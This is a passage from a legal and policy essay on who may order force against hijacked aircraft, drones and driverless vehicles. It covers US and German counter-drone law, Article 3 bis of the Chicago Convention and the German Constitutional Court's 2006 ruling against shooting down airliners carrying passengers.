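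The US military now publishes mostly information about the steps before force. The Western Air Defense Sector's *Operation Noble Eagle* explains that fighters or helicopters typically go up after other attempts at communication have failed, and guide the pilot out of the restricted area or to an airfield. The statements of 2001 remain the clearest public account of who may order fire, but the officers have changed since then and the conditions may have too. Hijackers who knew the exact conditions could try to avoid meeting them, which is a reason for secrecy. But secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether the power to order fire is still limited to a few senior generals or has been given to lower-ranking officers.

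Brazil set out its delegation in published law, so anyone can see which office is responsible. Under Article 303 of its aeronautical code, as amended in 1998, the air force may destroy an aircraft it has classed as hostile only after other means of coercion have failed and with the authorisation of the president or the president's delegate. A 2004 decree delegated this power to the commander of the air force for suspected drug flights. Shooting down such flights is much harder to defend than shooting down a renegade aircraft, because a plane carrying cocaine does not threaten to kill people on the ground.

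### Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention

International law limits such orders, whoever gives them. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. At the time, the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, required states only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they issued rules for their military aircraft. The United States argued that this already prohibited the attack. In May 1984 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that administers the treaty, unanimously adopted a more explicit rule, Article 3 bis.

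In paragraph (a), the states "recognize" that all states have a duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. If they intercept an aircraft, they must not endanger the people on board or the aircraft's safety. The paragraph does not change states' rights and obligations under the UN Charter.

The amendment took 14 years to collect enough ratifications. It entered into force on 1 October 1998 and now has 164 parties, according to ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*. The Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, after the amendment was adopted but before it entered into force (Papp 2016). Iran ratified the amendment in 1994, so the treaty rule did bind Iran when it destroyed Flight 752.

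The United States is not on the list. It may still be bound if the article only restates customary law, the unwritten rules that apply to all states. The word "recognize" supports that view, since states recognize a duty that already exists. The Justice Department's *United States Assistance to Countries that Shoot Down Civil Aircraft* (1994) accepted that this view had support, but cited one textbook against it.

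According to the same legal opinion, American negotiators proposed the sentence about the Charter to make clear that the ban would not restrict self-defence under Article 51. The Justice Department treated self-defence against an attack as the only recognised exception, so in its view states could not shoot down planes merely on suspicion of carrying drugs. It warned that US officials who passed tracking data to Colombia and Peru for that purpose might be aiding a crime under American law. Congress responded with a statute that protects such officials. Under the text on Justia, drug trafficking must pose an extraordinary threat to the other country's security, and that country must have procedures to protect innocent people, including effective ways to identify and warn an aircraft. The American statute cannot release Colombia from a treaty.

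This scheme fits renegade aircraft badly, because the drafters were thinking of states shooting at harmless intruders. The German article *Der Abschuss von Zivilflugzeugen als ultima ratio zur Abwehr von sogenannten Renegades* argues that shooting down a renegade aircraft violates the ban on using weapons. If so, the state needs to justify the order as self-defence under the Charter. *Civil Aircraft as Weapons of Large-Scale Destruction* places the problem between the rules for threats from other states and the rules for threats from private groups, which lawyers have traditionally kept apart. An attack on the scale of 11 September has a strong claim to count as an armed attack, but the flight of the confused man over Frankfurt, who acted alone in a light aircraft, does not.

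Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 3 bis covers a state's own aircraft. The text supports a broad reading, because it protects "civil aircraft" without adding "foreign". Those who read it more narrowly argue that the Convention regulates international aviation and the duties states owe one another, and that the drafters were reacting to an attack on another country's airliner. If they are right, a state's own constitution and human rights law, rather than Article 3 bis, would govern a decision to shoot down one of its own aircraft on a domestic flight. The disagreement matters in practice because all four aircraft hijacked on 11 September belonged to American airlines and were on domestic flights.

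The broad reading seems better, partly for a practical reason that the Justice Department raised about a similar phrase in American law. Officers who intercept a plane cannot reliably tell in flight whether or where it is registered, and smugglers sometimes paint over the number. If the ban depended on nationality, officers would have to guess whether it applied. Still, the text does not settle the point, and a government could argue for the narrow reading.

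### Cabinet, minister or commander

A state that is free to design its own chain of command has roughly four candidates.

| Who decides | Speed | Accountability | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Minutes, if reachable | One elected leader answers for it | Acts on simplified, second-hand reports |
| Cabinet | Slowest | Shared, so individual blame is harder to assign | Decides after the aircraft has arrived |
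| Defence minister | Minutes, with a deputy always on call | One named person answers to parliament | Hears only what the armed forces report |
| Commander or pilot | Seconds | Military discipline and the courts | Misses what other agencies know |

A quick decision at the top helps less than it appears to, because the order must still reach the pilots. Cheney needed only a moment to decide, but the message then took at least 16 minutes to reach officers who did not pass it on. Letting one minister decide instead of a cabinet helps only if the minister has a working line to the pilots and has practised using it. A pilot authorised in advance needs no such line. American rules have long recognised a commander's inherent right of self-defence, but protecting one's own unit is a much narrower judgement than deciding that an airliner is about to hit a city.

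The people on the spot and those in the capital also tend to make different mistakes. A pilot can often tell what an aircraft is, but has to be told who has taken control of it and why. If a fighter had reached the medical helicopter, the fighter pilot could have recognised it, which Cheney could not do from a shelter. But nobody had told the lead pilot from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia why he was in the air, and when he saw the Pentagon burning, he suspected a Russian cruise missile.

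No one should be able to destroy an occupied aircraft alone. A minister, or a deputy named in law, should authorise the attack on a particular aircraft, and the pilot should hold fire if what they see contradicts the report. A cabinet can do more good by approving the conditions and drills beforehand than by meeting during the flight. In Germany, this arrangement would require amending Article 35(3) of the Basic Law.

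If only the minister can give the order, nobody fires when the link to the minister fails. The American standing orders avoid this by letting a general decide, and a state facing repeated attacks might reasonably do the same. In ordinary times, however, most alarms are false, and a general who cannot reach the minister may also be unable to reach whoever knows that the flight is harmless.

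## Trying less destructive means first: drones and driverless vehicles

When a two-kilogram drone flies over a football ground, a police officer nearby, rather than the defence minister, usually has to deal with it. Because the drone carries no people, the main legal question is what the officer must try before using force. That question belongs to the necessity step of the proportionality test. An officer with two minutes to act cannot work through a legal test from scratch, so legislatures and agencies have begun to turn it into procedures that officers can learn in advance.

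### Six permitted actions in American law

The main American power over drones is section 124n of title 6, the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. Congress enacted it in 2018 for the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. It lists six things that their staff may do:

- (A) detect, identify, monitor and track a drone, if need be by intercepting its control signals
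- (B) warn its operator
- (C) disrupt control of it, for example by jamming
- (D) seize control of it
- (E) confiscate it
- (F) use reasonable force, if necessary, to disable, damage or destroy it

Most of these actions would otherwise be crimes. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can violate the same aircraft sabotage law that protects airliners. Seizing its controls may amount to computer hacking or even aircraft piracy. Listening to its control signals can violate the wiretap laws, and jamming its satellite navigation can violate the ban on interfering with satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that such laws long limited what police could do about drones. Section 124n sets these laws aside only for the agencies it covers,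 so a stadium's security guards who jam a drone still break the law.

The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, changed who may act against drones and when. Federal staff, who previously could act only to protect particular facilities or events, may now also act where it is "necessary to enforce the law, protect the public". This is a large expansion because it could cover a drone that breaks a flight rule but endangers nobody. State, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies received the power for the first time, but only against a "credible threat" to people, facilities, large gatherings, critical infrastructure or prisons. The federal power expires on 30 September 2031 and the local one three months later.

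Congress did not rank the six actions. Only the last includes the words "if necessary", so an agency could conclude that it may choose freely among the other five and start with whichever one its existing equipment can perform.

### How the 2026 rule ranks them

The two departments gave local agencies a ranking in July 2026. HSToday's *DOJ, DHS Set Counter-Drone Rules for State and Local Agencies* reports that their interim final rule took effect on 1 July and was open for public comment until 4 September. An interim final rule is binding immediately, while the departments that issued it consider whether to change it. In late October, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) were still urging changes to the final version on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, so the July text was still in force.

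The Department of Homeland Security's rule, 6 CFR Part 124, requires officers to use "the least disruptive effective means of mitigation available". If they have the equipment and the time, they should warn the drone's pilot first. Before disabling or destroying a drone, they must consider whether the threat outweighs the danger to others, and they may not take an action more dangerous than the threat. These requirements correspond to the necessity and appropriateness steps of the German proportionality test. The American rule may be slightly stricter on necessity, because officers must apparently prefer a milder method that works, even if a harsher one would work faster.

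A credible threat exists if a reasonable person with the operator's training would conclude that the drone poses a risk the operator can put into words. The signs include flying in restricted airspace, heading for a protected place, carrying an unusual load and ignoring warnings. Earlier flights over the same site may support the conclusion, but the officer also needs a current sign that this drone is dangerous. The definition does not require a hostile pilot, so a runaway machine can qualify. In that case, officers should give little weight to ignored warnings.

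The certified operator at the controls of the counter-drone system decides whether to use it. A superior may tell the operator to hold back, but may not order them to act if the operator thinks the threat is not credible or the response is excessive. The agency may not punish the operator for refusing in good faith. This arrangement is sensible for a small drone, because a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than it would with an airliner.

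Officers must also make reasonable efforts to check that the target is not an aircraft they know to be authorised. Such a check would probably have saved the border agency's own drone at Fort Hancock in February 2026, but the rule does not bind federal agencies, and the military fired that laser. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) describes a later memorandum in which five federal departments agreed on a common way to evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology without interfering with aircraft. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that Americans had lawfully registered more than a million drones by December 2024 and that most flights are legal, which is a good reason to check before firing.

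### Certificates, notices and reports

An officer who completes an online course and passes its test may detect drones, warn their operators and confiscate drones that are no longer flying. To jam a drone, take control of it or use force against it, an officer needs a second certificate, normally earned at a two-week residential course at the FBI's training centre in Alabama. The certificate covers only the types of equipment on which the officer has shown proficiency. The officer also needs an ordinary drone pilot's certificate, and the agency may use only technology on a federal list.

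The deadlines assume that the agency knows where it will be working:

| When | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| 30 days before | Notify the federal agencies of the place, dates and equipment |
| 7 days before | Submit an operations plan that a senior official has signed and a lawyer has reviewed |
| Within 5 minutes of switching on | Tell the FAA's contact point, so that air traffic control knows |
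| Within 48 hours of acting | Report the threat, the equipment used and any damage |
| Twice a year | Submit a summary of all its operations |

The agency does not need the Justice or Homeland Security departments to approve its 30-day notice, and it may go ahead if they don't reply. But it must coordinate with the FAA, which can restrict flights in the area. If something goes wrong, such as an injury or interference with an airliner, the agency must tell the FBI and Homeland Security immediately.

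An agency or officer who knowingly acts without the required coordination risks a civil fine of up to $100,000 per violation, or suspension of the power. The departments will not fine a first paperwork failure if the agency tried in good faith to comply and reported itself. Using more force than necessary does not incur this fine, though it can lead to an audit or the loss of a certificate, as well as any other remedies the law provides. The heaviest penalty specific to the scheme is therefore for failing to tell other agencies. That emphasis is defensible given what happened at Fort Hancock and Tehran, but it is odd that the fine does not also cover reckless shots.

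Jammers need further permission, because the SAFER SKIES Act did not set aside the law that requires a licence to transmit. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed this in a notice that quotes the departments' own rule (FCC, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that the mobile phone companies' trade association objects to how the commission's staff then dealt with jamming, arguing that the staff departed from the commission's earlier interpretation of "jamming".

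These measures require trained officers, and the United States has very few. The Congressional Research Service reports that by 1 July 2026 the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police forces, giving priority to cities hosting the football World Cup. *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reports that 29 governors asked for more training that October. Until they are trained, most American police can do little more under the new power than take the online course, detect a drone and warn its pilot.

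### Germany's 2026 amendment

Germany has responded to the shortage of equipment by letting the army help the police. The army could already do so before 2026, but the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), a report by its interior committee, records the government's explanation that soldiers who assisted a Land against drones could not use countermeasures.

The Aviation Security Act allowed nothing stronger than warning shots, which achieve little against a drone. In January 2025, under the previous government, officials drafted an amendment for two parliamentary groups, the *Formulierungshilfe für einen Änderungsantrag der Fraktionen SPD und BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN* (2025). The amendment would have added armed force against unmanned aircraft after the words "fire warning shots". It did not become law before the February election.

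The next government tried again with its *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025). The government told the Länder that drones were appearing almost daily, some presumably on spying and sabotage missions for foreign states, and that the police lacked the technology to deal with all of them. A new section 15a(2) would allow soldiers assisting under Article 35 of the Basic Law to use armed force against drones. The Bundesrat's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026) records that the Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026. The governing parties and the far-right AfD voted for it, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026).

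Under Germany's new law, a Land (federal state) that cannot cope with a drone asks the armed forces for help. The defence ministry can approve the operation, and soldiers may then use jammers or weapons, according to Gamereactor's *Germany grants military broader powers to counter drones*, which summarises the Reuters report. The ministry no longer has to coordinate with the interior ministry first, according to *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, a critical article in the left-wing daily junge Welt. The article also reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the Länder, approved the law. Soldiers may still shoot only if nothing else would avert an especially grave accident, a condition that the counter-drone company TYTAN quotes in its entry in parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, 2026).

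That condition excludes many of the flights that prompted the law. A drone photographing a barracks may be spying, but nobody expects it to cause a disaster. The faster approval is also unavailable when the Federal Government sends troops without a request to deal with a danger to more than one Land, since the whole cabinet must still decide. The amendment is most useful for a foreseeable danger at a fixed place, such as an airport or a summit, where the Land can ask for soldiers beforehand.

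For everyday cases, a better-equipped police force would help more. Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports that the Federal Police, who guard Germany's borders, railways and large airports, are due to get broader powers under a law that both chambers had approved by 25 September 2026. The cabinet's draft from October 2025, quoted in noows' *Drohnenabwehr* (2025), would let officers use suitable technical means against an unmanned vehicle on land, in the air or on water, or against its control link, if other measures were hopeless or much harder. That wording is looser than the American "least disruptive effective means", since an officer could skip a milder method just because it was much harder. General police law in Germany would still require the response to be proportionate.

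Neither Germany nor the United States lets the operators of power stations or chemical plants shoot down drones themselves. Members of the Bundestag have asked the government to authorise these operators to act, according to Table.Media's *German Bundestag wants to involve critical infrastructure operators more closely* (2026). The US Congress has only ordered a report, which must recommend how to extend powers to the owners of such sites if the police prove unable to protect the sites.

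### What each method endangers

The mildest method for the drone's owner may be the most dangerous for other people. The table compares the six common methods.

| Method | How it stops the drone | Who or what else it endangers | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns its control or navigation signals in noise | Phones, Wi-Fi, emergency radio and aircraft navigation nearby | The drone does not need the signal |
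| Takeover | Sends commands that the drone accepts as its operator's | Very little, if there is a safe place to land | The link is dead, encrypted or unfamiliar |
| Net | Tangles the rotors | People underneath, unless a parachute or another drone lowers the catch | The drone is fast or far away |
| Laser | Heats it until a part fails | Eyes and aircraft in line with the beam, and people underneath | In fog or rain, or if the beam cannot stay on target |
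| Interceptor drone | Rams it | People under two falling machines, and other aircraft | There is no time to launch |
| Gunfire | Hits it with bullets or pellets | People underneath and anyone in the path of a miss | The target is small, fast or distant |

Taking control of the drone is usually the best choice when it is possible, because the officer can pick where it lands. Which method to try next depends on where the drone is. Next to an airport, jamming satellite navigation could mislead an airliner far from the drone. A net legally counts as force, but using one over an empty car park endangers almost nobody. A rifle bullet that misses can travel several kilometres, so gunfire is a poor choice near a town even if the drone is over a field.

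The American rule counts disruption to communications as a harm, alongside falling debris and risks to other aircraft, so at some sites the officer should use a net before a jammer. An agency would misread section 124n if it treated the six actions listed there as steps to be taken in order.

The word "available" is a weak point in the rule, because an agency that buys only shotguns can truthfully say that nothing less destructive was available. Courts could examine the agency's planning as well as its final decision, as the European Court of Human Rights did in the case of the Gibraltar shootings. The American rule requires an agency to make plans and assess risks, but not to own more than one kind of equipment.

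### Why jamming may do nothing

A drone's radio receiver has to pick out its operator's commands from the background noise. A jammer adds noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas the jammer's advantage is roughly

J/S = (P_j / P_c) × (d_c / d_j)²

where J/S is the strength of the jamming relative to the commands when both reach the drone, P_j and P_c are the power of the jammer and the controller, and d_j and d_c are their distances from the drone. Suppose that the operator's controller transmits at 0.1 watts from 1,000 metres away, and that police jam at 10 watts from 500 metres. The jamming then arrives 100 × 2² = 400 times stronger than the commands. Some links can withstand a great deal of noise, for example by hopping between frequencies, but most hobby drones would lose contact.

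A drone that loses its link does what it was programmed to do. If it lands or flies home, jamming has worked. But a drone following a stored route may not need any commands, in which case it will fly on however much stronger the jammer is than the operator's signal. Some drones, including many in Ukraine, are flown by a person through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind them, and radio jamming can't block those commands either.

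Police can also jam the satellite navigation signal. The drone must then estimate its position from its own motion sensors, whose errors accumulate. In the simplest case, a constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With a cheap sensor that is off by 0.05 metres per second squared, the drone is 2.5 metres off after ten seconds and 90 metres off after a minute. At that distance it may still hit a target as large as a stadium, or it may hit something else. A drone that can compare its camera's view with a stored map can correct the error and stay on course. Spoofing, which feeds the drone false position signals, fails against such a drone for the same reason.

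Jamming can make a malfunction worse. A drone that has lost its control link may regain it, as the Navy's Fire Scout did in 2010, and police who jam that link take away the owner's best chance of regaining control. If satellite navigation is the only system still working, jamming it makes a drone on a predictable path start to drift. Before jamming either signal, officers should ask the owner what the drone will do without it.

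This matters legally because officials need not try a method that cannot work. Warning, jamming and takeover may all be useless against a drone that navigates by itself. Even under a carefully graded procedure, the officer can then choose only between kinds of force, and can reach the last resort within a minute of seeing the drone. This will happen more often as more drones fly themselves. Officials can still show some restraint, since a net is less dangerous than a rifle in most places, and clearing the ground under the flight path works however the drone navigates.

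### Stopping a driverless vehicle

A driverless car is easier to deal with than a drone in one respect, because it does not fall when it stops. Milder methods are also more likely to work, because the company that runs the car normally keeps a connection to it and wants it to obey the law. The rules therefore rely heavily on the company.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, which the governor signed in 2024, has applied since 1 July 2026. Driverless car companies must run a telephone line for emergency services and fit each car with a voice link, so that a police officer or firefighter beside it can talk to remote staff. Emergency officials can also send an electronic message that marks out an area, such as the streets around a fire. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave the area or stay out of it. If a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, an officer can issue a notice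 of noncompliance to the company.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system remotely while the vehicle is operating. The vehicle must also be able to put itself into a "minimal risk condition" by stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. The supervisor does not have to watch each vehicle constantly but must switch off the driving system without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.

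Neither set of rules gives the police their own remote switch. That is probably wise, because a hacker could steal it, and a fleet that stopped all at once on a motorway would be dangerous. But the police then depend on a company that may itself have lost control. If its network is down or has been hacked, an order to clear an area within two minutes achieves nothing. Officers are left with the physical means they use against any car, such as blocking the road or puncturing the tyres, and these are much harder to justify if there is a passenger inside. On land, the German draft clause for the Federal Police would fill part of this gap because it also covers technical measures against the vehicle's controls, which could be used, for instance, on an empty vehicle loose on an airport apron.

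Stopping a driverless vehicle can also do harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then began pulling over out of traffic, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, and dragged her about 20 feet. In December 2025, a power cut in the same city put out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stood still at junctions. Waymo said that a surge of requests from its cars to its remote staff had caused delays. An officer who wants to stop a whole fleet should expect similar delays, and should consider whether it would be better to move the cars out of the way than to halt them where they are.

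### Ten minutes to stop a runaway drone

Suppose a survey company's 20-kilogram drone loses its link over an American county. Instead of following its programmed route home, it flies at 15 metres per second towards a fair with 8,000 visitors, nine kilometres and ten minutes away. The last open fields on its path are six kilometres away, so the sheriff has about six minutes and 40 seconds to bring it down over land where few people are likely to be.

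The company phones the sheriff, so the sheriff doesn't need to identify the drone or warn its operator. The company says the battery will last another half hour, which is too long to wait for it to run down. A drone that has stopped following its emergency plan and is flying towards a crowd is a credible threat, even though nobody means any harm. The sheriff asks the fair's stewards to move people away from the flight path and under solid roofs, which requires no counter-drone certificate and helps whatever happens next.

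The next option is to take control of the drone. The sheriff's equipment may still reach it if the company's transmitter has failed, but nothing will if the drone's receiver has failed. Jamming the command link would only interfere with the company's attempts to reconnect. Jamming satellite navigation might make the drone land in a field, but only if its software works that way, which the company should know. Otherwise the best option is to send an interceptor to net the drone over the fields, and the officer must first check that no authorised aircraft is in the way. Gunfire would be worth considering only if the net missed and the land behind the drone was empty.

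The agency cannot give thirty days' notice here. When there is an imminent risk to human life, the rule allows it to act first and complete the missing notices within two hours. It must still make the five-minute call to the FAA and file the 48-hour report. The exception mentions only advance coordination, so it is less clear whether the agency may also act without the signed operations plan. But the exception would make little sense if the plan were still required, since no lawyer can review one in ten minutes. A jammer's licence is a separate requirement, which the agency should have met long before.

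The bigger problem is that the exception helps only an agency that already has a certified operator and approved equipment. Under the rule, staff with only the online certificate may not interfere with a drone in flight, even to save lives. They have to call a federal team or a better-equipped neighbouring agency, which will rarely arrive within seven minutes. A deputy who fires a shotgun at the drone anyway loses the protection of section 124n and could in theory be charged with aircraft sabotage. A prosecution seems very unlikely if the shot saved people at the fair, but the deputy has to decide whether to fire without knowing the outcome.

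Thirty days' notice is reasonable for planned events because it gives the FAA time to restrict flights and other agencies time to say what they will be flying. It is irrelevant to a sudden malfunction, and the life-saving exception is a little too narrow to cover every such case. A drone heading for an unstaffed electricity substation threatens critical infrastructure but may not put anybody's life at imminent risk. The agency would then have to give notice as early as it could, with enough time for several federal bodies to review it, and the drone would reach the substation before they finished.

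Fixed sites can avoid this, because the rule allows a standing operations plan for up to 365 days. Counties can also share a trained crew on call, though each operation must still meet the rule's conditions. In the final rule, the departments could extend the exception to serious damage to critical infrastructure and let a county approve a general plan for runaway drones that is not tied to a date or venue. They should also say how they will count emergencies, because repeated use of the exception can trigger a compliance review and eventually penalties. A county next to a busy drone delivery depot might have good reason to use it several times a year.

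## When innocent people are on board

The sheriff could consider netting or shooting the survey drone because nobody was inside it. If a machine carries passengers, most ways of forcing it down may kill them. Section 14(3) of Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the air force to shoot down an aircraft anyway if somebody evidently meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the clause down on 15 February 2006 on two grounds. It objected to who would decide, and it held that the state may not kill the passengers, whoever gives the order. Most of the argument since then has been about the second ground.

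### The Court's reasoning

The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law protects every life equally, however long the person has left to live. Parliament may limit this right by statute.
2. Any such statute must respect the human dignity guarantee in Article 1(1), under which the state may never treat a person as a mere object. This guarantee has no limitation clause, so no benefit to others can outweigh a violation.
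3. The state treats people as objects if its conduct calls into question their standing as persons with rights of their own. Judges have to decide this case by case.
4. The passengers of a hijacked aircraft are trapped and cannot influence what happens to them. If the state shoots, it alone decides that they will die, and it kills them "as a means to save others".
5. The state would therefore be treating as objects people who are victims themselves and whom it has a duty to protect. Parliament may not authorise that.

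The judges also stressed how little a minister would know about events on board. That uncertainty supports the ruling but is not essential to it. The Court found it inconceivable that a statute could allow the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless situation, "especially" when the facts are uncertain, so perfect sensors would presumably not have changed the result. In *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, a commentary from the year of the judgment, Lepsius nevertheless thinks that the outcome was easier to reach because the benefits were speculative and the deaths certain.

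Because of the second step, even a two-thirds majority in both chambers cannot restore the power to shoot. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Article 1. Müller, in *Identifying German Legal Approaches to Terror*, concludes that an amendment is impossible unless the Court reverses itself. If the killing infringed only the right to life, parliament could at least debate an amendment. Beltran de Felipe and Rodriguez de Santiago (2007), in *Shooting Down Hijacked Airplanes?*, call the Court's approach the "absolutization" of dignity, because it stops both parliament and government from weighing the passengers' lives against those of the people below.

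Commentators disagree about how the rights to life and dignity fit together. Lepsius thinks that the Court quietly separated the two after linking them for three decades, and went back to a 1950s formula that tests only whether the state treats people as objects. Replying to Lepsius in *Comment*, Ladiges points out that the Court found a violation of the right to life because the killing would violate dignity. The wording of the judgment supports Ladiges.

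### Means or side effect

Critics attack the fourth step most. Müller tests it with two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the tram is to throw a heavy man in front of it. Most people in surveys would divert the tram but not throw the man. A rescuer who throws the man needs his body to stop the tram, whereas one who diverts the tram would prefer the other track to be empty.

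The passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the rescue, since shooting down an empty aircraft would work just as well. Müller, drawing on work by the legal scholar Kai Möller, therefore describes the deaths as a side effect and not a means. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in Catholic moral theology, relies on this distinction. It holds that an act with a good and a bad effect may be permissible if the agent intends the bad effect neither as an end nor as a means, and the good effect is important enough.

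On that narrow point the critics seem right. The state does not use the passengers as the rescuer uses the heavy man, but it does not follow that the state may kill them. Beestermöller (2005), in *Ist im Krieg gegen Terrorismus alles erlaubt?*, written before the ruling, thought that the idea of "indirect killing" did not justify a shoot-down. One difficulty is how closely the destruction of the aircraft and the deaths are connected. Someone who diverts a tram no longer controls what it hits, whereas a missile that tears a fuselage apart kills the people inside in the same event. This makes it hard to claim that only the destruction of the aircraft was intended.

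Hans Welzel published a German version of the tram case in 1951. In it, a railwayman diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a full passenger train and kills a few workers on a siding. Most German criminal law scholars regard this as unlawful, even though the workers' deaths are a side effect. The object formula can also be read more broadly than the Court's phrase about means suggests. On this reading, the wrong lies in the state deciding by itself that innocent people's lives are at its disposal. Crooked Timber's *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners* (2011) quotes the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who explains the ruling by saying that the passengers cannot be used to save the people in the building. His explanation also needs the broader reading, because the critics dispute that the passengers are being "used".

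The broader reading is hard to reconcile with the Court's position on war. If an air force bombs an arms factory and kills people living next door, they are as blameless and helpless as the passengers. Yet the Court accepted in 1987 that the right to life does not rule out such deaths in a defensive war that complies with international law, and the 2006 judgment covers only operations outside a state of war. Ladiges sees a dilemma. The state cannot defend the country effectively if it may never kill innocent people in war, but if it may, then dignity counts for less in war, which hardly fits a guarantee that the Basic Law calls inviolable. Article 1 has no wartime exception, and the Court did not explain where one would come from. This is probably the weakest point in its reasoning. It is a reason to doubt that the ban is as absolute as the judges made it sound, though one could equally conclude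 that the law of war permits too much. Möller (2010) argues in *The right to life between absolute and proportional protection* that the right to life is absolute or nearly so in some circumstances, but in fewer than people sometimes assume.

### Five arguments for shooting

The Court considered and rejected five reasons for letting the state shoot down the aircraft. The simplest was that passengers know about hijackings and therefore consent to a shoot-down when they board. The judges dismissed this as an "entirely preposterous fiction". A defender of the Act could appeal instead to hypothetical consent. A rule that allows shooting might lower everybody's risk of dying, so a rational person who did not yet know whether they would be in the aircraft or the tower might choose it. But people are not equally exposed, since some fly every week and others work in tall buildings and never fly.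 Also, even if people would have agreed to the rule, it does not follow that they did.

Others argued that the passengers would die anyway. The Court answered that the Basic Law protects a life regardless of how long it will last, and that officials could seldom be sure that the passengers were doomed. Müller, who rejects much of the judgment, agrees with it on this point. If remaining lifetime counted, the state could compare the ages of the people in the aircraft and on the ground, or move dying patients out of hospital to make room for healthier ones. The last minutes may also matter greatly to somebody who wants to pray or phone home. The critics make a better argument when they accept that all lives are equal and reply that, if everyone on board will certainly die within minutes whatever the state does, holding fire saves none of them, while shooting could save others. This argument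 is strong, but only to the extent that the deaths are certain.

A third argument treated the passengers as part of the weapon. The judges thought that this openly denied the passengers' humanity, and it is hard to disagree. Robert Nozick offered a more respectful description in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called people "innocent shields" if, for example, an aggressor has strapped them to the front of a tank. They threaten nobody, but the defender cannot hit the tank without hitting them. Nozick left open whether the defender may fire. If the defender may never fire, aggressors have a reason to take shields. Ladiges makes this complaint about the ruling, because hijackers can be sure that the German state has no legal means of shooting them down as long as they keep innocent passengers on board. According to a University of Kent blog post, a fictional defence lawyer makes the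 same point in the film of Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*. The worry is reasonable, but it rests on a prediction about how terrorists choose targets. Nobody has crashed a hijacked airliner into a target in Germany in the twenty years since the judgment, though this proves little because such attacks are rare everywhere and locked cockpit doors have made them harder.

Some scholars argued that citizens may owe their lives to the community if nothing else can save it from destruction. The Court did not decide whether such a duty exists. It said that the Act dealt with grave accidents, including those caused by criminals or mentally unstable people, and not with attacks meant to destroy the state. An airliner flying at a parliament in full session could come close to such an attack, and the Court did not say what the state may do then. But a general duty to die for others would be hard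 to limit. It could require a healthy person to give up their organs to save five patients.

The argument that has kept the most support is that the people on the ground are innocent too, and the state has a constitutional duty to protect their lives. Otto Schily, then interior minister, relied on it. The judges replied that the state has wide discretion in how it protects people but may use only constitutional means. Lepsius welcomed this reply, hoping the courts would give duties to protect life less weight in future, and described the result as denying parliament the right to make tragic choices.

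Hörnle (2007), in *Hijacked Airplanes*, argues that people on the ground have a right to be protected by the state, that the passengers have a right not to be attacked by it, and that no theory of rights can settle this conflict. Hörnle concludes that officials may then save the greater number. Müller, by contrast, normally ranks the right not to be killed by the state above the right to be protected from someone else, partly because the Basic Law expressly mentions only the first. He would let numbers decide only if it were absolutely certain that the people on the ground would otherwise die.

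Müller admits that this would hardly ever happen. An airliner could still turn away until a few seconds before impact. At 800 km/h it covers about 2.2 kilometres in its last ten seconds, and if a missile hit it then, much of the wreckage would keep moving towards the target. Officials who wait for certainty may therefore be unable to save many people by shooting. They might reduce the damage to a building, as Müller suggests, but that is a much weaker reason to kill the passengers than saving a full stadium. Hörnle's position would make more difference in practice, but it would let officials kill people on a forecast that could be wrong.

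### Empty aircraft and attackers alone

The Court thought it obvious that shooting down an empty aircraft raises no objection on grounds of dignity. Attackers have human dignity too, but the Court reasoned that the state respects them as responsible persons when it holds them to the consequences of choosing to turn an aircraft into a weapon. They can save themselves at any time by giving up their plan. Because they created the situation, they also bear most of the risk that officials will misread their intentions.

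The power then only had to pass the ordinary proportionality test, and it did. Saving lives is an important enough aim, shooting could work in some cases, and no milder method would be equally effective. The judges also noted that people in the target area usually can't get out of the way, whereas the attackers can stop. The state must still consider whom the falling debris might hit.

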